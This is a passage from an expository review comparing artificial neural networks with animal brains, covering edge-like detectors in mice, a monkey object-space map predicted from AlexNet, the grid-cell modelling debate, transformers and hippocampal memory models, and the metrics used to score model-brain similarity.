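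The link to high-low frequency detectors is that the texture part favoured finer detail than the fixed part did in 76.5% of the neurons. Ding and colleagues then tested their predictive network on pictures in which stripes filled both an object and its background. It predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would respond most strongly to a picture with a boundary. The stripes on either side of the preferred boundary differed only in how fine they were for 39.2% of all the neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. These percentages come from the predictive network and are less certain than the recordings.

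Some units in both InceptionV1 and the mouse brain prefer coarse patterns on one side and fine ones on the other, apparently because this helps them find the edges of objects. But the mouse neurons also tolerate shifts mainly on the fine side, and Olah and colleagues described no such asymmetry in InceptionV1. Ding and colleagues compared the mouse neurons with simulated simple and complex cells, but not with the units of an image classifier. Generating 20 varied images for each of InceptionV1's detectors and checking for the same two-part structure would be a much better test than comparing verbal descriptions.

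The team's claim has become more cautious. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, an earlier preprint version of Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), suggested in its abstract that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits this, and the discussion says only that the feature may be common to both.

The mouse study is weaker evidence for transfer than a confirmed prediction, but stronger than a resemblance noticed afterwards. Researchers had already found the feature in artificial networks, and the method for generating images was not biased towards it. But nobody on the team appears to have predicted that it would turn up in mice. They may well have had it in mind when they interpreted the results, since one of them, Sophia Sanborn, had earlier discussed links between interpretability and neuroscience with Olah's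 team.

Universality is also a claim about circuits, and the mouse study provides a little evidence about those. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads in separate pathways, then combines the two into units that respond to either. The cortex might build tolerant neurons out of less tolerant ones in the same way. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse with a map of its wiring. They scored each neuron's tolerance on a scale from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. The receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending neuron on average, compared with 0.14 for pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting.

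The difference is in the right direction but small, and the pairs involve only 19 sending neurons. The resemblance is also partly by design. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed in 1962 that complex cells combine inputs from simple cells, and this idea later inspired the architecture of convolutional networks.

### A brain region predicted from a network

The clearest case of a successful prediction comes from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, which monkeys use to recognise objects. Some of its regions respond mostly to faces and others mostly to bodies, but the function of large areas in between was unknown. Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson* describes how Pinglei Bao, a postdoctoral researcher in Doris Tsao's laboratory, investigated these areas.

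Bao electrically stimulated one of the unexplained areas and used a brain scanner to see which other parts of IT cortex became active. This revealed a network of three regions. Their cells responded to seemingly unrelated objects, including spiders, helicopters and chairs, which all had thin protrusions. Bao then ran the same pictures through an image classifier called AlexNet and applied principal components analysis to each layer, to find the directions along which the activations varied most. In one layer, a leading component was high for spiky objects and low for faces, as were the cells' responses.

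Bao wondered whether IT cortex was laid out as a map of the network's top two components. One roughly separated stubby objects from spiky ones, and the other animate objects from inanimate ones.

| | Stubby | Spiky |
|---|---|---|
| Animate | Faces: regions already known | Bodies: regions already known |
| Inanimate | Radios and cups: regions predicted | Helicopters and chairs: regions found by stimulation |

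No known brain region preferred stubby inanimate objects, but a deep network had predicted that one would. Bao showed monkeys pictures of such objects while monitoring their inferotemporal (IT) cortex, and found a set of regions that responded to them. He said that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a deep network had correctly predicted an unknown feature of the brain.

Bao, She and colleagues published the result in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* (2020), less than three months after Olah and colleagues had described what such a success would mean for universality. Bao and colleagues also found that the map repeats at three successive stages of IT cortex, and that cells at later stages are less sensitive to the angle from which the monkey sees an object.

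The prediction was less demanding than it sounds, though. Someone who has the labels "spiky" and "animate" and knows of regions for three of the four combinations could guess without a neural network that there might be a fourth. AlexNet suggested the axes, but it didn't predict where in the cortex the missing regions would be or how large.

The axes also depend on the images. Bao and colleagues first used 1,224 images, showing 51 objects from 24 angles each. When they repeated the analysis with 1,593 images of other objects, the second component separated curved shapes from straight-edged ones, instead of animate objects from inanimate ones as before. Eight other networks gave maps broadly similar to AlexNet's, which suggests that the map doesn't depend heavily on the choice of network. But a principal component describes how activations vary over a particular set of images, and the network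 may not use it.

The theory does fairly well on a more quantitative test. Bao and colleagues described each object by its position on 50 components and modelled each cell as responding in proportion to the object's position along a single line through that space. This explained about 49% of the variance in the responses, which is substantial for such a simple rule but well short of the 88% or so that a perfect model could have explained, given the cells' own variability.

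Later work complicates the idea of a single space. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) uses one set of 60 AlexNet components for objects in general and a separate set for faces. The general set captures 80.9% of the variance in AlexNet's responses to objects but only 61.6% of the variance in its responses to faces.

### Do other animals have the same map?

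If the map reflects something general about recognising objects, other species should have it too. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) provides some support for this in tree shrews, small mammals fairly closely related to primates. Individual cells in their visual system preferred different sectors of the same AlexNet space, including the sector containing faces.

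The human evidence is mixed. Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025), in *Mapping object space dimensions*, review two brain-imaging studies. In one, there were human brain areas that responded most to each of the four combinations of stubby or spiky and animate or inanimate, but their layout differed from the monkey's and didn't clearly repeat at successive stages. According to the other, the faces in earlier picture sets, including the one used with monkeys, were all stubby and the bodies mostly spiky, so a region that prefers faces could be mistaken for one that prefers stubby animate things. When that study used pictures that separated shape from category, object-selective areas showed strong effects of category and animacy but only limited effects of spikiness.

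Kidder and colleagues suspected that brain imaging, which follows slow changes in blood flow, might miss a brief signal. They reused the second study's 52 pictures, which include stubby and spiky examples of faces, bodies, manmade objects and natural objects. Their measure of spikiness was

P² / 4πA

where P is an object's perimeter and A its area. A circle scores 1, a square about 1.3, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide about 3.9. Twenty people watched the pictures at five per second while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The recordings did contain information about spikiness, but it appeared earlier, faded sooner and was weaker than the information about category and animacy. When the researchers replaced the pictures with plain silhouettes, spikiness became the dominant dimension.

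Human studies hadn't reproduced the monkey result, so Xu and Chun (2025), at Yale, also returned to the question with better-matched spiky and stubby objects in *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices*. *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex*, by Hu, Chun and Xu, summarises the group's findings. Some human regions prefer spiky objects whether or not they are animate, and others respond to animacy regardless of shape, but in the monkey each set of regions prefers a particular combination of shape and animacy.

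Human brains therefore seem to encode both properties but to arrange them differently, so the evidence supports the predicted feature better than the predicted map. The test of the network's prediction is also slightly indirect, because Kidder and colleagues measured how spiky the objects were instead of using the positions AlexNet would give them.

### Counting the misses

All of these cases are hard to weigh without knowing how many comparisons failed. InceptionV1's first five layers contain more than a thousand units, and the matches with brains involve only a few families of them. If researchers compared 200 features with the brain, and each had a 5% chance of resembling some known cell by coincidence, they would expect ten matches even if the two systems had nothing in common. The real numbers are unknown, because a researcher who looks for a feature in the cortex and doesn't find it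 has little incentive to publish that result.

Some features found in artificial networks probably don't occur in brains. InceptionV1 has units that detect the way fur parts, presumably because it had to learn to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog. A macaque has no obvious need for such a detector. Researchers seem unlikely to report that one is missing, so its absence never gets counted as evidence against universality.

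Maps of the cortex have a similar problem. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, tested 15 properties of objects, including animacy, size, heaviness and naturalness, on brain scans of three people who had viewed 8,640 photographs. All 15 produced smoother maps across the cortex than shuffled ratings did, and none was clearly dominant. Many of these properties are correlated; for example, animate things tend to be natural and able to move. An axis taken from a network will probably correlate with at least one of the 15, and would then seem to organise the cortex too. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* (2023) also describes a map with many more than two dimensions.

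This makes the smooth layout of Bao's map weaker evidence, but it doesn't account for the regions for stubby objects, which nobody had described until the network led researchers to look for them. That is one successful prediction, and the studies discussed here don't show how often such predictions succeed. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to list features from several networks in advance, look for all of them in the same recordings, and report how many they found. They could repeat the search with features from untrained networks to see how many matches arise by chance. This no longer looks impractical, because a method like the one Ding and colleagues used in mice can screen thousands of neurons overnight.

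## Do grid cells show that one mathematical account can fit a network and a brain?

Finding the same feature in a brain and a network doesn't explain why both have it. For grid cells, researchers have tried to explain this by starting with a network's training task and mathematically deriving the pattern its units learn. This is one of the most developed attempts at a theory that covers both systems, and its proponents and critics have argued over it for years.

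A grid cell is a neuron in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fires whenever an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places. These places form a hexagonal lattice across the floor, in which each point has six nearest neighbours. Torkel Hafting and colleagues described the cells in rats in 2005, and other researchers later found them in mice and bats. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, instead each fire in one or several seemingly random places.

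*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) lists four facts that a theory should explain. Grid cells fire at the points of a hexagonal lattice. They come in groups called modules, and cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts but never rotated. Each animal has a handful of modules with different spacings. Some cells, called conjunctive cells, fire at lattice points only when the animal faces a particular direction.

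### Keeping track of position

Most theories of grid cells involve path integration, tracking one's position from one's own movements. For example, someone who walks three steps north and four steps east in the dark can work out that the starting point is five steps away.

A module makes this kind of updating easy because all its lattices are shifted copies of one another, so the active cell and the animal's next step determine which cell fires next, wherever the animal is. If the brain instead had a separate cell for every place, the active cell and the step would also determine the next cell, but the brain would need a huge number of cells. If each cell fired at several random places, combinations of cells could represent far more places, but the brain would have to learn separately which combination follows which.

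One module can't distinguish places that are a whole lattice spacing apart, but several modules together can. On a line, a module that repeats every 3 steps and another that repeats every 4 can distinguish 12 positions with only 7 cells, by the Chinese remainder theorem.

In *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, Burak and Fiete (2009) built a network by hand that does path integration with such lattices, using only the rat's velocity and heading. In this type of model, called a continuous attractor network, the connections between neurons keep a pattern of activity stable until a signal about movement shifts it. Conjunctive cells can move the pattern because each receives input from grid cells that share its lattice and excites grid cells whose lattice is shifted in its preferred direction. According to Dorrell and Whittington, connections that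 neuroscientists estimated from spike timing match this shifted arrangement.

One mathematical account already fits the brain fairly well, but theorists devised it for the brain and set the connections themselves. It explains how a circuit could produce hexagons, but not why hexagons would be a good solution to any problem. Training a network to navigate looked like a way to find out, because training, not a theorist, would set the connections.

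### Networks that learned to navigate

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained recurrent networks to report their position from a stream of velocities. Some units developed grid-like maps, though many of the lattices were square rather than hexagonal like those in the brain. Other units responded near walls or in parallel bands, as some entorhinal neurons do.

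In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that hexagonal patterns had appeared in a larger network. They trained it with dropout, which randomly silences units. The usual measure of such patterns is the grid score, which is high if a unit's map looks the same after a rotation of 60 degrees. In 2023, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that the grid scores of Banino's units were no higher than those of smoothed random noise. Banino's network also usually failed when the simulated animal walked past the edge of the training area.

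### From training targets to hexagons

Ganguli, whose comparison of brains and birds appeared earlier, helped develop the unified theory. An early version dates from 2019. Sorscher and colleagues wanted to explain why some trained networks develop square lattices, others irregular patterns and others hexagons.

Their networks receive velocities and are trained to produce the activity of simulated place cells. The researchers choose what this activity looks like. In the version that leads to hexagons, each place cell is most active at one location, and its activity falls below baseline in a ring around that location. A narrow bell curve minus a wider one has this shape.

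The theory simplifies the problem to a single unit. Let g be the unit's activity at every location on the floor, and let P contain the target activity of every place cell at those locations. The unit should help reproduce the targets without needing negative activity:

minimise ‖P − ggᵀP‖² + s(g), subject to gᵀg = 1

Here s(g) is a penalty for negative values. The first term equals a constant minus gᵀPPᵀg, so it is smallest when g is the top principal component of the targets. Each entry of the matrix PPᵀ measures how similar the targets are at two locations. If the place cells cover the floor evenly, this similarity depends only on the displacement between the locations. The principal components are then approximately waves, which form parallel stripes of high and low activity across the floor.

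The shape of the targets determines which waves win. For a narrow bell curve of width σ₁ minus a wider one of width σ₂, the strength of a wave with frequency k is

A exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − B exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where A and B are the total sizes of the two bell curves. If A and B are both 1 and the widths are 1 and 2, the strength is 0 at frequency 0, about 0.47 at frequency 1 and about 0.14 at frequency 2. An intermediate frequency therefore wins. With a single bell curve, the strongest component would be at frequency 0, which is uniform activity with no pattern.

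Waves of the winning frequency are equally strong in every direction. On a plot where distance from the centre stands for frequency and angle stands for direction, these waves form a ring. Any mixture of waves from the ring reproduces the targets equally well, so the first term of the equation has the same value for every mixture.

The walls of a square room complicate this, because only certain waves fit inside it. When the targets are broad, the ring is small and passes near only a few of the allowed waves, which run parallel to the walls. These combine into a square lattice, like the ones Cueva and Wei found. Narrower targets make the ring larger, so it passes near many allowed waves, and the network learns irregular mixtures like Banino's.

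Requiring activity to be nonnegative breaks the tie. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, a 2025 paper with a different theory of grid cells, writes out the relevant pattern as the sum of three waves:

A(r) = cos(q₁·r) + cos(q₂·r) + cos(q₃·r)

The vectors q₁, q₂ and q₃ have equal lengths and point 120 degrees apart. Since reversing a wave's direction leaves its stripes unchanged, the three sets of stripes cross at 60 degrees. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) notes that the sum reaches its maximum of 3 only where all three waves peak together, and that those places form a hexagonal lattice.

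The sum never falls below −1.5, whereas the sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. If we rescale the patterns to have the same variance, the lowest value is about −1.22 for hexagons, −1.41 for a single set of stripes and −2 for a square lattice. Hexagons have tall peaks and shallow troughs, which suits a neuron that can't fire at a negative rate.

Sorscher and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The penalty favours trios of waves whose frequency vectors sum to zero, and three vectors of equal length do so only if they point 120 degrees apart. In simulations, three quite different architectures developed square, irregular or hexagonal patterns under the conditions the theory specifies.

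This is close to what a theory of networks and brains should look like, because it explains a pattern found in both and specifies when the pattern should disappear. But the equation has no velocity term, and one of the three architectures developed hexagons without doing path integration.

### More than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the claim that path integration leads to grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, optimiser and training targets. A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

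Most of the networks learned to navigate, but few had any units that met this lenient standard. The search was, if anything, biased towards finding grids, because the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced them before.

Whether grid cells appeared depended mostly on the training targets. Networks trained to report coordinates didn't develop them, and neither did networks whose simulated place cells had a simple bell-curve shape. Grid cells appeared only with a small subset of targets that had a suppressed surround.

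Even the scaling of the two bell curves mattered. The earlier papers described subtracting two curves of equal height, but their code used a "difference of softmaxes", which gives the curves equal totals. Equal totals make A equal to B in the formula above, so the uniform component cancels out. With equal heights, the wider curve has the larger total and the uniform component dominates. Networks trained on the targets described in the papers didn't develop grids. Schaeffer and colleagues also searched densely among other differences of bell curves, within the range where the theory predicts lattices. One run out of 1,086 did better than the softmax targets, and two other runs with that run's settings but different random seeds did poorly.

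The networks also usually learned a single module. Its spacing depended on the width the programmer had chosen for the targets, so the models didn't predict the spacing in animals. When the simulated place cells had several fields of varying sizes, as many real ones do, the networks still tracked position accurately but had no grid cells.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that these models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them. By contrast, they point out, hand-built attractor models predicted that relationships between grid cells would persist across environments and behavioural states, and that a module's activity would lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The trained networks of Sorscher and colleagues also contain an approximate torus. This is a real similarity to the brain, but the networks reproduced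 a known result.

### What the two sides still dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results agree with their theory, because hexagons appear exactly when the theory predicts them.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) disputed this in a further response, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The reply had shown that grids were robust to target widths between 11 and 13 centimetres. Schaeffer's team varied the width from 8 to 20 centimetres and found the grids very sensitive to it, even in networks of the same size as Sorscher's. They also found that the nonnegativity constraint increased the number of both square and hexagonal lattices. The reply's new code produced square lattices from simple bell-curve targets only with a high dropout rate and particular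 training settings.

The two teams agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both accept that the Fourier structure of the targets is crucial. Schaeffer and colleagues say they object to presenting grids as a natural result of path integration when the researchers had chosen targets that favour grids, not to fine-tuning itself. I think they are right, because the summary and highlights of the 2023 *Neuron* paper emphasise path integration, although the theory is mostly about how to encode position.

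Sensitivity to settings alone wouldn't rule out the account, since the brain could simply use the right ones, as Dorrell and Whittington point out. The suppressed surround is a bigger problem, because real place cells don't appear to have one and simple bell curves fit them better. Place cells also cluster around borders, landmarks and rewards, whereas the derivation assumes that they cover the floor evenly. The mathematics can therefore correctly explain why a trained network develops hexagons but not why a rat has them.

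A peer reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* identified a related confusion. Researchers can use a model to test whether grid cells serve a particular function if they already know the brain's biological constraints, or to find out which constraints matter if they already know the function. But if they adjust both until grid cells appear, the result is much weaker evidence about either.

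### Newer explanations

Recent theories give path integration the more specific role of explaining why the lattices of different grid cells line up. Dorrell and Whittington argue that grid cells are not the most efficient way to encode position. Theories based only on efficiency can produce hexagonal lattices, but the lattices of different cells are rotated relative to one another, often by about 30 degrees. Lining them up would not help a brain that only needed to encode position, because cells with matching lattices all fail to distinguish the same places. It makes sense if the brain also has to update its estimate of position after every step. When researchers add path integration to these models, the lattices align.

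The number of modules depends on how the training objective rewards telling places apart. Some objectives keep rewarding a network for separating two places that it can already distinguish. Others stop once the places are distinct enough, which encourages the network to work on the pairs it still confuses. When neurons are scarce, Dorrell and Whittington find that the best codes are as follows:

| Reward for separating places | Without path integration | With path integration |
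|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Place cells with one field | One module of grid cells |
| Stops once they are distinct | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

When there are more neurons than places to distinguish, ordinary place cells are always best. This explanation therefore depends on scarcity, in this case of neurons, as the earlier arguments for convergence do. It also assumes that neural activity is nonnegative and has a fixed overall size. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that derive several aligned modules as the best solution. One is their own, and the other comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who have also criticized trained grid-cell models.

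Other theories derive hexagons from different assumptions. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) requires that a step of a given length always change the network's activity by the same amount, whatever the direction. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* also starts from equal treatment of all directions, and argues that three waves are the fewest that can achieve it. In that account, hexagons don't depend on the nonnegativity constraint. As with edge filters, finding the pattern in a brain can't tell us which theory is right. Experimenters would have to measure something else on which the theories differ.

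One such thing is how the system updates its position. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023, *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*) removed units from a trained network and found that its grid cells weren't crucial for this process, called path integration. Units that responded in bands performed it. According to Dorrell and Whittington, a 2025 analysis by Tianhao Chu and colleagues explains why. In that analysis, the network splits movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems, which band-like units solve, and then builds the grid cells from the bands.

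Mice seem to be different. When Mariana Gil and colleagues disrupted grid cells but left other spatially tuned cells intact, the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington consider the behavioural evidence strong, although Sorscher and colleagues caution that grid cells are hard to separate cleanly from the rest of the entorhinal cortex. If Dorrell and Whittington are right, trained networks and brains can have very similar maps but use them differently. In Marr's terms, they share a problem and part of an encoding, but not the whole algorithm. No model of this kind yet explains all four facts that Dorrell and Whittington list, and the conjunctive cells are the main gap.

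### Transformers and the hippocampus

James Whittington and colleagues found a more formal connection between artificial networks and theories of the brain, which they describe in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021). It concerns attention, the step in which a transformer retrieves information from earlier in its input. The transformer compares a query q with a set of stored keys kₛ and returns an average of the associated values vₛ, with more weight on the closer matches:

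output = Σₛ softmax(q·kₛ) vₛ

Many models of the hippocampus store memories by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. In a simple version, the network links each position code gₛ to what the animal observed there, xₛ. When the animal returns with position code g, the connections produce

recalled observation = Σₛ (g·gₛ) xₛ

Apart from the softmax, which gives the best matches extra weight, this is the same calculation. Position codes act as queries and keys, and observations act as values. A standard transformer needs labels that give the position of each input in the sequence. Whittington and colleagues replaced these labels with codes that the network learns and updates after each movement, much as in path integration. The modified transformer developed spatial representations like those in the brain.

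This equivalence doesn't depend on how anyone measures similarity, unlike a resemblance between two maps. But it connects transformers to models of the hippocampus, so whether the mathematics describes a real hippocampus depends on how good those models are. Whittington and colleagues say explicitly that they do not infer a close relationship between the brain and transformers from the similar representations they learn. The connection still suggests a new mechanism for place cells, which neuroscientists could look for in animals.

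## How alike are the representations of models and brains, and can the measurements be trusted?

How similar a whole layer of a network and a whole area of the brain appear depends on how researchers measure similarity. They usually show both systems the same pictures or sentences and reduce the match to a single score. Three common scores can lead to completely different conclusions about the same data.

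### Three ways to score a match

An encoding model is a fitted formula that predicts a neuron's response from a network's activations. In the usual linear version, the predicted response to picture i is

r̂ᵢ = w·aᵢ + b

where aᵢ lists the activations of one layer. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit the responses to most of the pictures, then test the formula on the rest. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use ridge regression, which minimises

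Σᵢ (rᵢ − w·aᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, because a layer with thousands of units could otherwise fit the noise. The score is the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for the neuron's own variability. If the raw correlation is 0.6 and the neuron's reliability is 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.6/√0.81, or about 0.67. Squaring this gives a score of about 0.44, so the layer explains about 44% of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

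Centred kernel alignment (CKA) involves no fitting. Subtract each unit's average activation, then compare the responses to every pair of pictures by multiplying the two lists of activations unit by unit and adding up the products. This gives one table of similarities for the network, K, and another for the brain, L. CKA measures how well the tables agree:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

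It equals 1 if the tables are identical up to a scale factor.

The overlap of nearest neighbours ignores how similar two pictures are and considers only which pictures are closest. If Nᵢ is the set of k pictures closest to picture i in the network, and Mᵢ is the set of k closest in the brain, then

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k

Here is a made-up example with a network of two units and a brain with one recorded neuron:

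| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on grass | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog on sand | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Car on grass | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Bus on sand | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Unit 1 separates animals from vehicles, as the neuron does, while unit 2 responds to the ground. The encoding model explains 100% of the neuron's variance because it can use unit 1 and give unit 2 zero weight. CKA is only 0.24 because unit 2 has larger activations, which largely determine the network's table of similarities. The nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1 is zero. The cat's nearest neighbour is the car in the network, where both are on grass, but the dog in the brain.

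All of these scores are correct. The encoding model measures whether the layer contains the neuron's information, whereas the other two scores depend on how prominent that information is.

### Networks that predict the visual cortex

Encoding models became popular after Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported in 2014 that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it tended to predict the responses of neurons in the IT cortex of monkeys. The researchers had not trained the networks on neural data.

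*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes Brain-Score, a benchmark that uses this method to rank models. For each recording site in V4 and IT cortex, its developers fit a linear mapping on 90% of the pictures and test it on the remaining 10%, then repeat with different test pictures. They average the results with scores for how well the model predicts people's choices and the timing of activity in IT cortex. For most models, they use the layer that best predicts the neurons.

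A good score is easy to over-interpret. Language models such as BERT, which have never processed an image, can help predict how a person's visual cortex responds to a photograph. Some researchers took this as a sign that language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* tested this idea with 1,000 captioned photographs, four people and six macaques, and found very similar patterns of scores in the two species. Since macaques have no language, the captions probably help predict brain responses because they mention what is in the picture.

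### Language models and slow brain signals

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings, made while people read or listened to text. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, call this the most cited study of its kind. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that predicted words better also tended to predict brain activity better, which Schrimpf's team took as evidence that prediction is fundamental to how people understand language. Untrained transformers also did surprisingly well, so the team suggested that the architecture itself might make a model's computations more brain-like.

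Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth objected that a model has to learn many things about language to predict words well, and any of these could explain the match between models and brains. They also found that the layers of a language model that were best at predicting the next word weren't the best at predicting brain activity.

Hadidi and colleagues found a more basic problem. In one of the datasets, ten people read short passages in a brain scanner, one sentence at a time. Schrimpf's team randomly assigned sentences to the fitting or test set, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other. An encoding model can therefore score well just by detecting which sentences were close together in time.

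To measure this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about language. It assigns similar activations to items close together within a passage, and unrelated activations to items from different passages. With random splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the dataset of passages, over half in another, and nearly all in the third.

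They then held out whole passages or stories for testing. The timing model's score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed significantly higher. In two of the datasets, the layers that had done best with random splits now tended to do worse than the others. GPT-style transformers, which process only the preceding text, no longer consistently beat recurrent networks or transformers that process text in both directions. Simple variables such as a word's position and the rate at which words arrive performed competitively with trained language models and fully accounted for what untrained models could predict.

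These results weaken Schrimpf's conclusions about prediction and architecture, but they don't show that language models and brains have nothing in common. On all three datasets, models that take account of context still predicted brain activity better than models that give each word a fixed representation. Hadidi and colleagues also emphasise that many other studies had already held out continuous stretches of text.

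### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model can also miss large differences between a network and a brain. In the example of the cat and the car, it did not use unit 2. A network could have thousands of such units with no counterpart in the brain and still get a perfect score.

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) therefore reversed the regression and predicted each of a network's units from recorded neurons. The neuron in the example predicts unit 1 perfectly and unit 2 not at all, so the average is 50%. The paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings.

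Muzellec and Kar could explain about half of the variance in the responses of monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) neurons using artificial neural networks, but they couldn't predict many of the networks' units from the neurons. When they predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the predictions were about equally good in both directions.

This comparison between monkeys makes it less likely that the asymmetry is just a product of noisy or limited recordings. It doesn't rule that out, because some of the unmatched units may resemble neurons that the electrodes missed. But the units that the neurons could predict were better than the others at predicting human behaviour, which suggests that the division between shared and unshared units is meaningful.

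Kostousov and colleagues tried to reduce the asymmetry. They trained image networks with an extra penalty that controls how quickly variance falls off from one principal component to the next, roughly as

variance of component n ∝ n^(−α)

A larger α concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. The researchers then compared the networks with recordings from 168 sites in monkeys' IT cortex. With the largest values of α, the neurons explained 29% of the variance in the units, up from 12%. A combined score that penalises asymmetry, 2FR/(F + R), rose from about 20% to 31%. Here F and R are the percentages of variance explained in the two directions.

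They call the loss in the other direction modest, but their rounded figures imply that the share of neural variance the networks explained fell from perhaps 50 or 60% to about 33%. A network whose activity varies along fewer dimensions should also be easier to predict from almost anything, so a higher reverse score doesn't necessarily mean the network is more like a brain.

The match may also depend on what the monkey is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two monkeys and reported lower alignment when the monkeys had to discriminate between objects than when they passively viewed the same images.

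Some researchers would use differences between animals as the standard for every comparison. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a test that a model passes if its activity differs from a brain's by no more than two brains differ from each other. Comparing animals also helps researchers choose how to map a model onto a brain. Pairing units with neurons one by one may be too strict, while a flexible regression may fail to separate the right mechanism from a wrong one. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) suggests finding which mappings researchers need to align one animal's brain with another's, then using the same mappings for models.

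### Model metamers

All these scores also depend on the choice of stimuli. A network and a brain can respond similarly to ordinary photographs but be sensitive to different changes in them.

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A screen can mix red and green light to match a pure yellow, for instance. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made equivalent stimuli for networks. They recorded a layer's activations a(x₀) for a natural image x₀, started again from noise, and repeatedly adjusted the new image x to minimise

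‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖²

Once the two sets of activations nearly match, the later layers receive almost the same input for both images, so the network classifies them the same way. If people's visual systems ignored the same differences as the network, people should see the same kind of object in the new image.

People often couldn't recognise metamers made from the late layers of vision networks, or those made from hearing networks. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so many of these blind spots are specific to one network rather than required by the task. Changes to the networks, including training on images altered to fool them, made the metamers more recognisable, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

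How recognisable a network's metamers were also had little to do with its scores on standard brain benchmarks. This makes sense because those benchmarks mostly use natural images, while a metamer can look like coloured static. Fitting an encoding model to photographs of dogs cannot reveal whether the network also treats some static as a dog. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, likewise question whether high scores on natural images indicate that a model and a brain share an algorithm.

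### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Current networks could differ from brains in all these ways and still be approaching a common representation as they improve. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are like shadows of a deeper reality.

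They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit a network that has to do many tasks, as the contravariance principle also implies. Larger networks can represent a wider range of functions, so different designs are more likely to come close to the same best solution. And deep networks tend to learn simple functions that fit the data, which narrows the choice further.

As evidence, they showed that vision networks that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than weaker ones did. They also gave pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language models, and compared each item's nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks.

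The highest overlap between language and vision was about 0.16, though, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong. This is far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, but about five in six of the neighbours still differed.

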